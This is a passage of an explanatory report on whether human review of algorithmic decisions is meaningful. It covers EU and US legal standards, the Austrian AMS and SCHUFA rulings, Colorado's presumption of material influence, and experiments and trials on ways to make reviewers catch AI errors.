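*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Its averages are less likely than a single study's results to reflect an unusual algorithm or group of reviewers. On average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

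A simple example is consistent with both averages. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time, an AI 90%, and the two together 82%. Together they are 12 percentage points more accurate than the doctor alone, but 8 points less accurate than the AI alone. Whether adding a person or an algorithm improves decisions therefore depends on which one the organisation would have used otherwise.

An older review by Hemmer and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result by counting articles. People assisted by an algorithm did best in only 16 of the 53 articles that reported all three scores.

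Combining a person with the AI tended to give better results than either alone when the person was better at the task, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising the AI's mistakes, which is what $p$ represents in the formula at the start. Combinations also did worse on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options than on creative tasks such as writing a text, and most of the reviews that governments require are choices between fixed options.

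The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have improved a lot since then. If the pattern still holds, reviewers should now lower accuracy on more tasks, because the AI is better than the person checking it on more tasks. But many of these experiments gave people and the AI much the same information. The Colorado teams, by contrast, had heard an allegation that wasn't in their algorithm's data, and a better model trained on the same records would still lack that information.

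## What do courts and regulators accept as real human involvement?

Laws on human review generally require a person to be genuinely involved, but few require the review to improve decisions. Courts and regulators have mostly judged involvement by the reviewer's authority and training and by the organisation's internal rules. An Austrian court cleared the AMS algorithm on that basis in September 2025, although AMS had never put it into full use. In November 2026 Colorado adopted rules that also consider how much time the reviewer had. An adviser with full authority but only ten minutes per client would probably have satisfied the Austrian court but might well fall short under Colorado's rules.

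### Why the label matters

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. Safeguards must protect the person in all three cases, and under the contract and consent exceptions they include the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

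The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to describe an algorithm as a second opinion. If a caseworker decides who gets a training course and treats the score as one consideration among several, the decision isn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply, though the rest of the GDPR still does. If the caseworker just passes on the score, a public employment service would normally need a law authorising automated decisions.

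European regulators saw this loophole early, and their guidelines require a reviewer who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in a case involving Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said its staff had made the decisions. The court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications those staff had.

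### When a score is already a decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt and supplies the score to banks. Someone who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of the score but got only general information. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision.

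On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice was also concerned that applicants would lack protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. They could not get an explanation from the agency, which knew how the score worked, and the bank generally could not supply one.

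Having a person at the bank was therefore not enough. In the earlier notation, a test of authority concerns whether the final decision $D(1)$ *could* differ from the algorithm's output $A$. The SCHUFA test concerns how much the output influences the result, which is closer to comparing $D(1)$ with $D(0)$, the decision the reviewer would have made without seeing the output.

This influence is hard to prove from an organisation's records. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with poor scores. If its staff would have refused 94 without the scores, they hardly drew on them. If they would have refused only 50, the scores added 45 refusals. The bank's files would show 95 refusals either way. The court set no numerical threshold and didn't prescribe a way to tell the two cases apart.

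### The Austrian case, from ban to acquittal

On 16 August 2020, Austria's data protection authority prohibited AMS from using the algorithm unless it had a suitable legal basis by 1 January 2021, according to a judgment of the country's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). AMS had planned to make the system compulsory for advisers on 1 January.

The authority objected mainly that no statute specifically authorised this kind of profiling, which created new information about each client. It also thought the system made automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22. It accepted that AMS's guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but objected that these internal instructions did not bind AMS and that nobody could check compliance with them. An adviser might rely on the score alone in individual cases.

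AMS appealed, and on 18 December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban. It interpreted Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention. Under the guidelines, advisers had to discuss the score with the client, record any disagreement and then decide, so the court saw no reason to consider the process fully automated.

The authority had also argued that, because AMS had cut counselling times, advisers might routinely adopt the score, which would make the decision automated after all. The court replied that whether AMS made sure its staff used the processing lawfully was a separate question from whether the processing itself was lawful, and lay outside the case. Short appointments, the most likely cause of rubber-stamping, therefore did not affect the outcome.

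The Supreme Administrative Court set this judgment aside on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, and the Federal Administrative Court had to consider the case again. PPC Land, a news site that covers data protection and marketing, says the reversal rested on the EU court's precedent. The lower court had assumed that any human intervention takes a decision outside Article 22, but under the SCHUFA ruling a score is itself a decision when someone else draws strongly on it.

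### What persuaded the court in 2025

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for AMS a second time, this time after considering how much influence the score would have. PPC Land's account of the ruling lists the features the court relied on. AMS had trained advisers to assess clients independently and to consider things the model left out, such as motivation, debts, housing and detailed qualifications. Advisers had to interview every client before assessing them. They could correct the computer's value, and the system could not later overwrite the correction. An adviser who doubted a result could see an explanation of it and ask a designated colleague to check whether it was plausible.

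AMS offices also tracked how often advisers changed the computer's value, so that managers could step in if someone routinely accepted it. Each office had an ombudsperson for complaints. The court concluded that the advisers' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive", and distinguished the case from SCHUFA for that reason.

These precautions are sensible, and better than those in some systems that organisations have used. Poland's software recorded every change a counsellor made to a profile, whereas Austria's monitoring would have looked for advisers who never made one. But Polish counsellors hardly ever corrected the result, even though they interviewed every client first and had the power to change it, two of the features that impressed the Austrian court.

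The interview requirement is also weaker than it sounds, because the interview had to come before the adviser's assessment but not before the score. According to the undisputed facts in the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's judgment, AMS wanted the result to be an "Ausgangspunkt", or starting point, from which the adviser and the client would work out an assessment together. That makes the result a first opinion, which the court could accept because Article 22 doesn't require reviewers to form their own view first.

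The data protection authority argued, citing expert reports, that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendation without using their discretion. The court answered that AMS had taken enough measures to prevent and correct this, and that there were "no indications" that advisers would let the score decide. Research on automation bias gives the authority's argument considerable support. But the court's confidence in training also had some basis, since hotline workers in Allegheny County knew their tool's weaknesses and seem to have compensated for some of them.

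The finding of "no indications" is weak evidence because AMS had only run a pilot, so there was little behaviour to examine. The court had to judge the rules and safeguards instead, as courts normally must when a regulator bans a system before its launch. None of the features PPC Land lists concerns how many clients an adviser has or how long an appointment lasts.

The ruling came too late to be of practical use to AMS. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the ban also covered storing and processing the data, and that AMS deleted everything connected with the system in autumn 2020, losing most of a project worth about €2.5 million. Johannes Kopf, the head of AMS, welcomed the ruling as proof that it had acted lawfully, but said it would not revive the system and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public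 Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) describes the decision as supporting the tool's continued use, although AMS had already deleted it. The court ruled out a further ordinary appeal, so the authority could file only an extraordinary one.

### What newer laws require as proof

Four more recent sets of rules describe the reviewer in different ways, and three of them leave out time.

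| Rules | Apply from | What the reviewer needs or must do | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring | Competence, training, authority and support, and the ability to override the output | Not mentioned |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | February 2026 | "Meaningful" involvement in taking the decision | Not mentioned |
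| California's rules on automated decisions | January 2027 | Understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | Not mentioned |
| Colorado's rules on automated decisions | January 2027, with enforcement on hold | Independent review of substantial other information, with authority and expertise | "Time reasonably necessary" |

To see how much these differences matter, take the adviser from the earlier example, who has 30 clients a day and ten minutes for each. A proper review would take 20 minutes. The adviser knows how the system works, may change any category with one click and needs nobody's permission. Suppose also that each set of rules covers the office. (In reality, California's apply only to businesses, so a public employment service would fall outside them.)

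The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Under Article 14, reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to suitable people. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026.

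The adviser with ten minutes would meet the requirements on competence, training and authority. A lawyer could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but the Act doesn't say so. A reviewer who is aware of automation bias may also lack the time to look for the evidence that would overcome it. McClune (2026), in the opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that the Act requires someone who can override the system while organisations penalise the person who does. The Home Office's one-sided paperwork is one such penalty, and a reviewer could have every qualification in Article 26 and still face it.

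The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Under its 2025 law, a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. The data protection regulator says in its established guidance on AI that reviewers must take an active rather than token part, and must have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

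A ten-minute review could pass or fail this standard, depending on what the adviser does in that time. The distinction now matters less in the UK, where organisations may make many solely automated decisions if they offer safeguards such as a chance to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. The Austrian model used health impairment as an input, so for a similar system in the UK, it would still have mattered whether its decisions counted as solely automated.

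California's test is more concrete. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision based on that analysis.

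The adviser clearly meets the requirement for authority but may not meet the one for analysis. Suppose a client mentions a job promised for the spring, and the adviser confirms the label "far from the labour market" because there is no time to ask about it. On a strict reading, the adviser has not analysed relevant information. California's rules therefore address lack of time indirectly, when it leads a reviewer to skip the analysis. A business could easily show that its staff had authority, but would find it much harder to show what they analysed in each case. How much of that analysis it must show will probably depend on enforcement.

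### Colorado's presumption

In May 2026, Colorado's legislature replaced an earlier AI law that had never taken effect. The new law covers technology that an organisation uses "to materially influence a consequential decision", including decisions on jobs, loans, housing, insurance and essential public services. When a person formally makes the decision, whether the law applies therefore depends largely on whether the technology's output materially influences that person.

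The state's Department of Law answered that question in rules it adopted on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, an output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if the organisation reviewed it before or during the decision and it ranks, scores or classifies a person or makes a recommendation about them.

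Under the rules, the presumption applies when a hiring manager sees each candidate's AI score, even if the manager also reviews work samples and interviews every candidate. The employer can probably rebut the presumption in that case, but only with evidence of the manager's review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

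The evidence can include proof that the decision-maker independently analyzed "substantial information" other than the output, had the authority and expertise to do so, and "had the time reasonably necessary" for it. The law firm Fisher Phillips, which Staney quotes, writes that "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

In the Austrian case, the court in Vienna had little evidence of how advisers would behave. This favoured AMS, because there was no sign that they would defer to the score. In Colorado, the same lack of evidence would leave the presumption in place.

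Full authority would not be enough for the adviser with ten minutes per client. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, the office would struggle to show that the adviser had the time reasonably necessary. It might do better if the adviser gave 14 clients a full review and confirmed the other 16 in a minute each, because it could then supply evidence of proper review for the 14. But the law would then cover the score for some clients and not for others on the same day, so a cautious office would probably treat the score as covered for everyone.

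While the state was drafting the rules, business groups objected that this approach was too broad. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wanted the rules to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law whenever a person "retains full decision authority". Under that proposal, an adviser who consulted such a tool would need only the authority to decide. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked the state to narrow the presumption to match the statute. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations called for stronger rules. According to Byte Back (2026), a blog on data privacy law, the state had proposed two versions of the test in August, one of which made the presumption easier to rebut.

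The presumption will sometimes be wrong, because a manager who glances at a score after choosing a candidate may ignore it, as the veterinary radiologists who answered first mostly did. But asking reviewers whether a score influenced them does not solve this, since few of the analysts in Anthropic's trial mentioned the agent that had swayed them. So there is a good case for requiring the organisation to produce other evidence.

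Colorado's list lets an employer point to having "made a decision that was not consistent with" the output, but this item deserves more suspicion than the others. Such a decision shows that the reviewer was able to disagree, but it is little evidence of how the reviewer handled the cases in which they agreed. An organisation that accepts 995 outputs and rejects five could present the five as proof of independence, even if staff had picked them at random.

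### What follows if the review doesn't count

Failing Colorado's test has milder consequences than failing Article 22. An employment service that makes a solely automated decision in the EU without a valid exception breaks the law. In Colorado, an organisation that can't rebut the presumption may keep using the score, but it must then tell people who get a bad result what part the tool played, within 30 days. If they ask for a person to review the decision, it must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI may not assist in that review.

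Of all the parts of the scheme, this later review deals most directly with the pressures on reviewers. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) proposed that, where feasible, the reviewer should be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Senior managers could not steer the reviewer, and the organisation would have to protect the reviewer from retaliation. It would also have to keep timestamps and a written justification whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output. Timestamps would reveal approvals as fast as those reported at Cigna, and requiring reasons for every outcome would avoid the one-sided burden seen at the Home Office.

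The reviewer would still know the original decision, which could anchor their judgment even if no AI were involved in the review. The draft also accepted that some reviews can be meaningful without reconsidering the person's case. In one of its examples, a shop's system refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the limit, and confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence.

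Another example requires a fuller review. A property company declines to renew a tenant's lease because the system counted rental violations, but an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. The system had no record of the investigation, so rerunning it would not help, and the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence. The job promised for the spring is also a fact the system has no record of.

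Colorado law entitles people to a human review only as far as it is commercially reasonable, and PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) notes that the adopted rules set out when a company can decline. Under the August draft of the rules, whether a review was reasonable depended on the harm to the person and whether it was reversible, weighed against the cost of the review, the organisation's size and the availability of qualified reviewers. After a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as housing, a review was presumed reasonable unless the organisation could show otherwise.

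It may be some time before anyone knows how strictly Colorado will apply these requirements. Staney reports that in early December 2026 the rules had been adopted but were not yet final, and that a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI had suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations get 60 days to correct a violation. During the drafting, the attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", a promise Crenshaw criticised as too vague for businesses to plan around.

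Review on request at least takes less time than careful review of everyone. Suppose an office refuses training to 300 clients a month and 30 ask for a second look. Spending an hour on each request would take 30 hours, while spending ten more minutes on each of the 300 initial decisions would take 50. But the clients who ask may not be the ones the system got wrong, and a client who accepts a mistaken category as a fair description of their prospects is unlikely to ask.

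## Which changes make human review work better?

Rules like Colorado's require an organisation to prove that its reviewers assessed a case properly, but don't specify how to ensure that they do. Most proposed remedies target one cause of rubber-stamping, such as anchoring or the extra work of disagreeing, and researchers have tested few of them on people doing their real jobs. Making reviewers record their own answer first reduced over-reliance in one well-known experiment but didn't help in a newer one with doctors. The strongest results come from breast screening in Sweden, where radiologists stopped double-reading every scan and used an AI's score to decide which ones needed a second reader.

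### Answering before the algorithm does

If anchoring is the problem, the obvious remedy is to have reviewers commit to an answer before they see the algorithm's. Much of the current interest in this idea goes back to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Its term "cognitive forcing" comes from medicine, where it covers checklists, diagnostic time-outs and other devices that interrupt a quick judgement.

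The study's 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. For each one, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

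When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people in the three forcing designs and 49% for people with no AI. The forcing designs therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost when people saw the suggestion immediately.

Over all the questions, though, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy, at 57% against 56%. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these figures imply how people did when it was right. If $a$ is that accuracy for people who saw the suggestion immediately, then

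$$0.75a + 0.25 \times 0.08 = 0.56,$$

which gives $a = 72\%$. The same calculation for the forcing designs gives 67%. Forcing seems to have gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about five when it was right. On those numbers it would lower accuracy overall with any AI that was wrong less than about 21% of the time. The five-point loss is a rough estimate that could be noise, but a remedy that makes people more sceptical will probably cost something when the advice is good.

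The experiment also doesn't show that answering first works better than the other two forcing designs, because the three did not differ significantly. Waiting 30 seconds may work just as well, and for an adviser who sees 30 clients a day it would take only 15 minutes. Staff might not welcome either change, since participants found the forcing designs more complex. Participants who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an office that chose its software by staff satisfaction could easily pick a worse design.

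*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on having doctors answer before they see the AI's answer, using an AI that got steadily worse. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, it was right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the last. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened, recorded an answer and their confidence in it, and could revise both after seeing the AI's answer.

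Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the group that answered before seeing the AI's answer got 52% right, against 65% for the group that saw it first. With only 24 people in each group and widely spread scores, this gap has a standard error of about seven points, so it could be chance, and the two groups did equally well overall. The trial found no benefit from answering first, even when the AI was failing badly and the remedy should help most, but it isn't good evidence of harm either.

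More worryingly, many doctors gave up sound answers that they had recorded independently. Their first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but their confidence in them fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. They seem to have concluded from the repeated disagreements that they were the ones making mistakes, which is reasonable for someone who believes the AI is right 96% of the time. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, while 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system.

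The blocks always came in the same order, and in the last one the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, so the trial can't separate the effects of the two faults. Almost half the participants had no professional experience. Even so, the trial shows a weakness in having reviewers record an answer first. Doing so produces a second opinion in the strict sense, but it doesn't give reviewers a reason to stand by that opinion.

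Asking reviewers for their own answer first also takes more time, because they have to work out every case themselves and then compare. An office that is already too busy for proper reviews won't have time for this. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the extra work might at least preserve diagnostic skills. An office could save time by asking for a first answer on only a random tenth of cases. This would do little to stop reviewers from anchoring on the algorithm's answer in the rest, but the office would learn what its staff would have decided alone and how often they drop a right answer for a wrong one.

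### Explanations and confidence scores

In the meal experiment, explanations didn't help reviewers recognise the algorithm's mistakes, as they are supposed to. The display listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised, and whenever its suggestion was wrong, the ingredient with the most carbohydrate was missing from the list. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have seen the mistake, but the people shown these lists got just 8% of such questions right.

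Buçinca and colleagues think that people rarely work through each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign of competence. This fits the dermatologists who kept or dropped a correct answer depending on whether the model's citations looked supportive. An explanation is most likely to help if the reviewer can check it faster than they could redo the case. A list of ingredients can be checked that quickly, so the participants' failure suggests that being easy to check is not enough.

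Participants who also saw a percentage for the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure did no better than those who saw only the explanation. A confidence score takes less of a reviewer's time than the other remedies, but a reviewer who learns that the AI is 60% sure still has to work out whether it is wrong in this case. The score may be more useful for deciding which cases get a full review.

### Finding out what reviewers miss

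Most review systems miss mistakes in accepted outputs, because an approved mistake looks exactly like a correct decision. In response to the heart-sound trial, Neely (2026) proposes in *A human in the loop is not a control* that organisations plant known errors among the cases and measure how many their reviewers catch. Data protection officials in the EU recommend much the same. Anthropic's dangerous command was also a planted error, and the result led the company to stop relying on manual approval.

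Planting cases is a good way to measure how often reviewers catch errors, but it takes more cases than one might expect. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 28% to 72%. If the reviewer catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to between 40% and 60%. An office with ten advisers could plant ten cases for each and learn a fair amount about the office's overall catch rate, but little about any one adviser's. At ten minutes a case, reviewing all 100 would take about 17 hours of staff time.

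It is less clear whether planted errors also make people more careful. Advisers who know that a wrong category might be a test have a reason to check, at least until they learn to recognise the tests. Neely offers the idea as a commentator and reports no trial of it. A hospital can plant an old scan among the new ones, but a job centre can't easily invent a client who turns up for an appointment. It could show the adviser a false category for a real client, but someone would have to reliably correct it afterwards, whatever the adviser did, or the client could lose a training place.

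When reviewers must give reasons only for overruling the algorithm, agreeing with it takes less work. Requiring reasons for both decisions is meant to remove that difference. If both take equally long, an adviser with a full waiting room no longer saves time by confirming a category that is probably wrong.

The time this takes depends heavily on how much writing the rule requires. Nine minutes of writing for each of 30 clients would take up 270 of the adviser's 300 minutes. One line per client, at a minute each, would take 30 minutes. The office could also make the two answers equal by asking for no reasons, but then it would lose the written record.

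The evidence for requiring reviewers to write a reason when they agree is indirect, and some of it is discouraging. The analysts in Anthropic's trial gave sound professional reasons for choices that coin flips had largely determined. A written reason for agreeing may therefore just repeat the algorithm's argument. Software that drafts the reasons, as in Sweden, would remove even the minute of thought that goes into writing them.

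An independent audit avoids this problem. The office draws a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted, and a second person decides each case without seeing the algorithm's output or the first reviewer's decision. An auditor who knows either one can be anchored by it, just as the first reviewer can be anchored by the output.

A moderately sized sample can rule out a high error rate. If a share $e$ of accepted outputs is wrong, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen cases contain no error is $(1-e)^n$. For $e = 5\%$, this falls below one in 20 at $n = 59$. An office that audits 59 randomly chosen accepted cases and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% are wrong, assuming the auditor recognises errors. At 20 minutes per case, the audit takes about 20 hours, and the office does not need to repeat it every week.

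Auditing can also catch faults that no single reviewer could see. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and software makers are better placed than doctors to notice a malfunction, because they can track results over many patients. A doctor who disagrees with four of ten suggestions can't tell whether the AI is failing or the cases are hard, but a hospital that sees the rate of disagreement double within a week has good reason to investigate. Discrimination is also easier to detect across many cases. But monitoring mostly protects people whose cases come later. It helps those whose cases went wrong before anyone noticed the pattern only if the organisation reopens them.

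### Giving up on full review of every case

The remedies so far give reviewers more work when they already have too little time. Another approach is to select which decisions they examine, since they can't examine them all.

Reviewers seem to dislike checking every decision. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often went through the answers one by one, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI was prone to, or to concentrate on borderline marks. The researchers recorded participants' experiences but did not measure how many errors each approach caught.

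A simple calculation supports the preference. The adviser with 30 clients has time for about 14 full reviews. Suppose, as before, that a full review detects 80% of wrong categories and a rushed one detects 40%. If the office selects about half the cases for full review, and these contain a share $c$ of the errors, the adviser will catch $0.8c$ of all errors. Rushing through every case would catch 0.4 of them, so selecting cases works better whenever $c$ is above one half, which requires a selection only slightly better than random.

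Choosing which cases to review is hard. Cases near a threshold or with incomplete records are sensible candidates, but an algorithm's uncertainty estimate reflects only the data it has. A client whose former employer has promised him work in the spring may be classified as a clear case because the promise isn't in the data, and selective review would then miss him. Reviewing a random sample of the apparently clear cases as well would show how often this happens. In the EU, an office would also need a legal basis for deciding the unreviewed cases automatically.

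Choosing what to review may also keep people interested. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they checked an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive. A filter that let them pick which conversations to read made it more stimulating, but they still doubted whether their corrections mattered. They had some reason to, since the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once. Eight tutors are too few for statistical analysis, but it seems plausible that reviewers who never learn what happens to their corrections will make fewer of them.

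In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues propose reducing fatigue by rotating reviewers, training them to notice when they are tired, and building deliberate pauses into AI agents' work. Rotation looks promising because Claude Code testers who had seen many prompts refused less often, unless those testers were more careless to begin with.

A budget for overrides addresses the opposite worry, that reviewers overrule good algorithms too often. Pokharel and colleagues work out how a caseworker should spend a fixed number of overrides. With $k$ left and $\tau$ cases to go, including the present one, the caseworker should overrule the default only if the gain $\Delta$ is at least what the override would be worth later:

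$$\Delta \geq V(\tau - 1, k) - V(\tau - 1, k - 1),$$

where $V$ is the total benefit the caseworker can expect from the remaining cases. Suppose one override is left for two cases. In half of all cases overruling gains nothing, and in the other half the gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 points. The override would be worth 25 points on average if saved, so the caseworker should use it now only for a gain of at least 25.

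The main result is that how often the caseworker overrules depends on how the gains are distributed across cases. Multiplying them all by ten would not change it. If a few cases offer far larger gains than the rest, as when housing prevents an imminent crisis, the caseworker should save overrides for them. If the gains are all fairly similar, there is little point in waiting.

The model assumes that the caseworker can see how much each override would gain, which most of the bail judges were bad at judging. If a court halved its judges' overrides and the remaining ones were no better chosen, it would halve both the harm done by the unskilled judges and the good done by the skilled ones. A budget improves the choice of overrides only if judges know which of theirs are doubtful. Pokharel and colleagues did not test whether a budget improves decisions. Their St. Louis data cover 2008 to 2014,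 when caseworkers had no formal scoring tool, so the researchers inferred a default policy from the placements and counted departures from it as overrides.

A budget for overrides would also be useless in offices like Poland's, where counsellors hardly ever overruled the computer. It would be dangerous when a system breaks down. Doctors allowed to overrule the heart-sound AI once in every ten recordings would have had to accept nine wrong answers in the last block.

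### Letting the machine read first

The most thorough test of a redesigned review is MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in southwest Sweden. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. From April 2021 to December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or a procedure in which an AI system read each mammogram first.

The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the radiologists saw the score before they began reading. For scans with a score of 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists were supposed to switch these marks on only at the end of their own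 reading.

So the AI gave a first opinion about how risky the scan was and a second opinion about where to look. The trial's designers wanted the score to anchor the radiologists' judgment, which is usually considered a fault in human review. They called this a "beneficial bias" and expected it to reduce false alarms on low-risk scans and missed cancers on high-risk ones.

In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, which reported on cancers found after screening. The table combines their results with those of Hernström and colleagues.

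| Result | AI reads first | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and raised almost no more false alarms. (Readings are not hours, and a high-risk scan may take longer to read, so the saving in time could be somewhat smaller.)

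The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. They matter because they include the cancers that screening missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of less than 20% would count as no worse than double reading, so the new procedure narrowly passed.

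The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% may overstate the benefit. These percentages are the share of all known cancers, including interval cancers, that were found at screening, which was 338 of about 420 in the AI group and 262 of about 355 in the other group. Two random groups of this size should have had roughly the same number of cancers, so most of the 65 extra ones are probably cancers that double reading would have found at a later screening. Finding them early may well save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and finding those would improve the percentage without helping the woman. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of early cancer, which makes this less of a worry.

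The radiologists did not rubber-stamp the AI's warnings. The AI flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of scans as "extra high risk", and radiologists were instructed to call those women back for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They called back only 38.9% of them, overruling about 400 of the AI's 655 strongest warnings, which helped to keep false alarms down.

The radiologists may also have learned to use the AI better during the trial. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), an interim report on the first 80,033 women, found a 20% increase in detected cancers. By the end of the trial, the increase was 29%. One explanation Hernström and colleagues consider is that radiologists came to trust the AI after seeing what further tests revealed about the women they had called back.

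Keeping the two opinions separate might have worked less well. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which the AI acted as an independent third reader and radiologists did not see its results. Scans above a set score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had picked them out. This also did better than conventional reading. But Hernström and colleagues note that two earlier studies that added AI to a single radiologist's reading found only 4–5% more cancers than double reading. They suggest that MASAI's gain was larger partly because radiologists had the AI's information while they read. This is only a guess, because the studies used different software.

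MASAI compared two complete procedures, so it can't show how much of the difference in results came from the score, the marks or the extra attention to high-risk scans. It used one AI system and one make of scanner in a single region, and it didn't test the AI without a radiologist.

### What a job centre lacks

An employment service that let its algorithm go first and had advisers concentrate on the difficult clients would lack several things that made this approach work in Sweden.

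Screening decisions can be checked against outcomes. A biopsy shows within weeks whether a woman who was called back has cancer, and the cancer registry later reveals many of the cancers radiologists missed. An employment office seldom learns whether a category was right, because of the selective labels problem. Its advisers therefore can't learn from their overrides as the radiologists could, and its managers would struggle to notice if the new procedure made things worse.

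The radiologists were also specialists in the task the AI performed. Eleven of the 16 read more than 5,000 screening scans a year, and Lång and colleagues report that only those with more than two years' experience could read a scan alone. Advisers, by contrast, are trained to counsel people. Forecasting is at most a small part of their work, and the caseworkers in Fribourg were not good at it.

Sweden could reduce its radiologists' workload because it started with two readers for every scan. When it dropped the second reader for 93% of the women, a radiologist still looked at each woman's whole image. Most job centres have one adviser per client, so a similar cut would leave many clients with no human reviewer.

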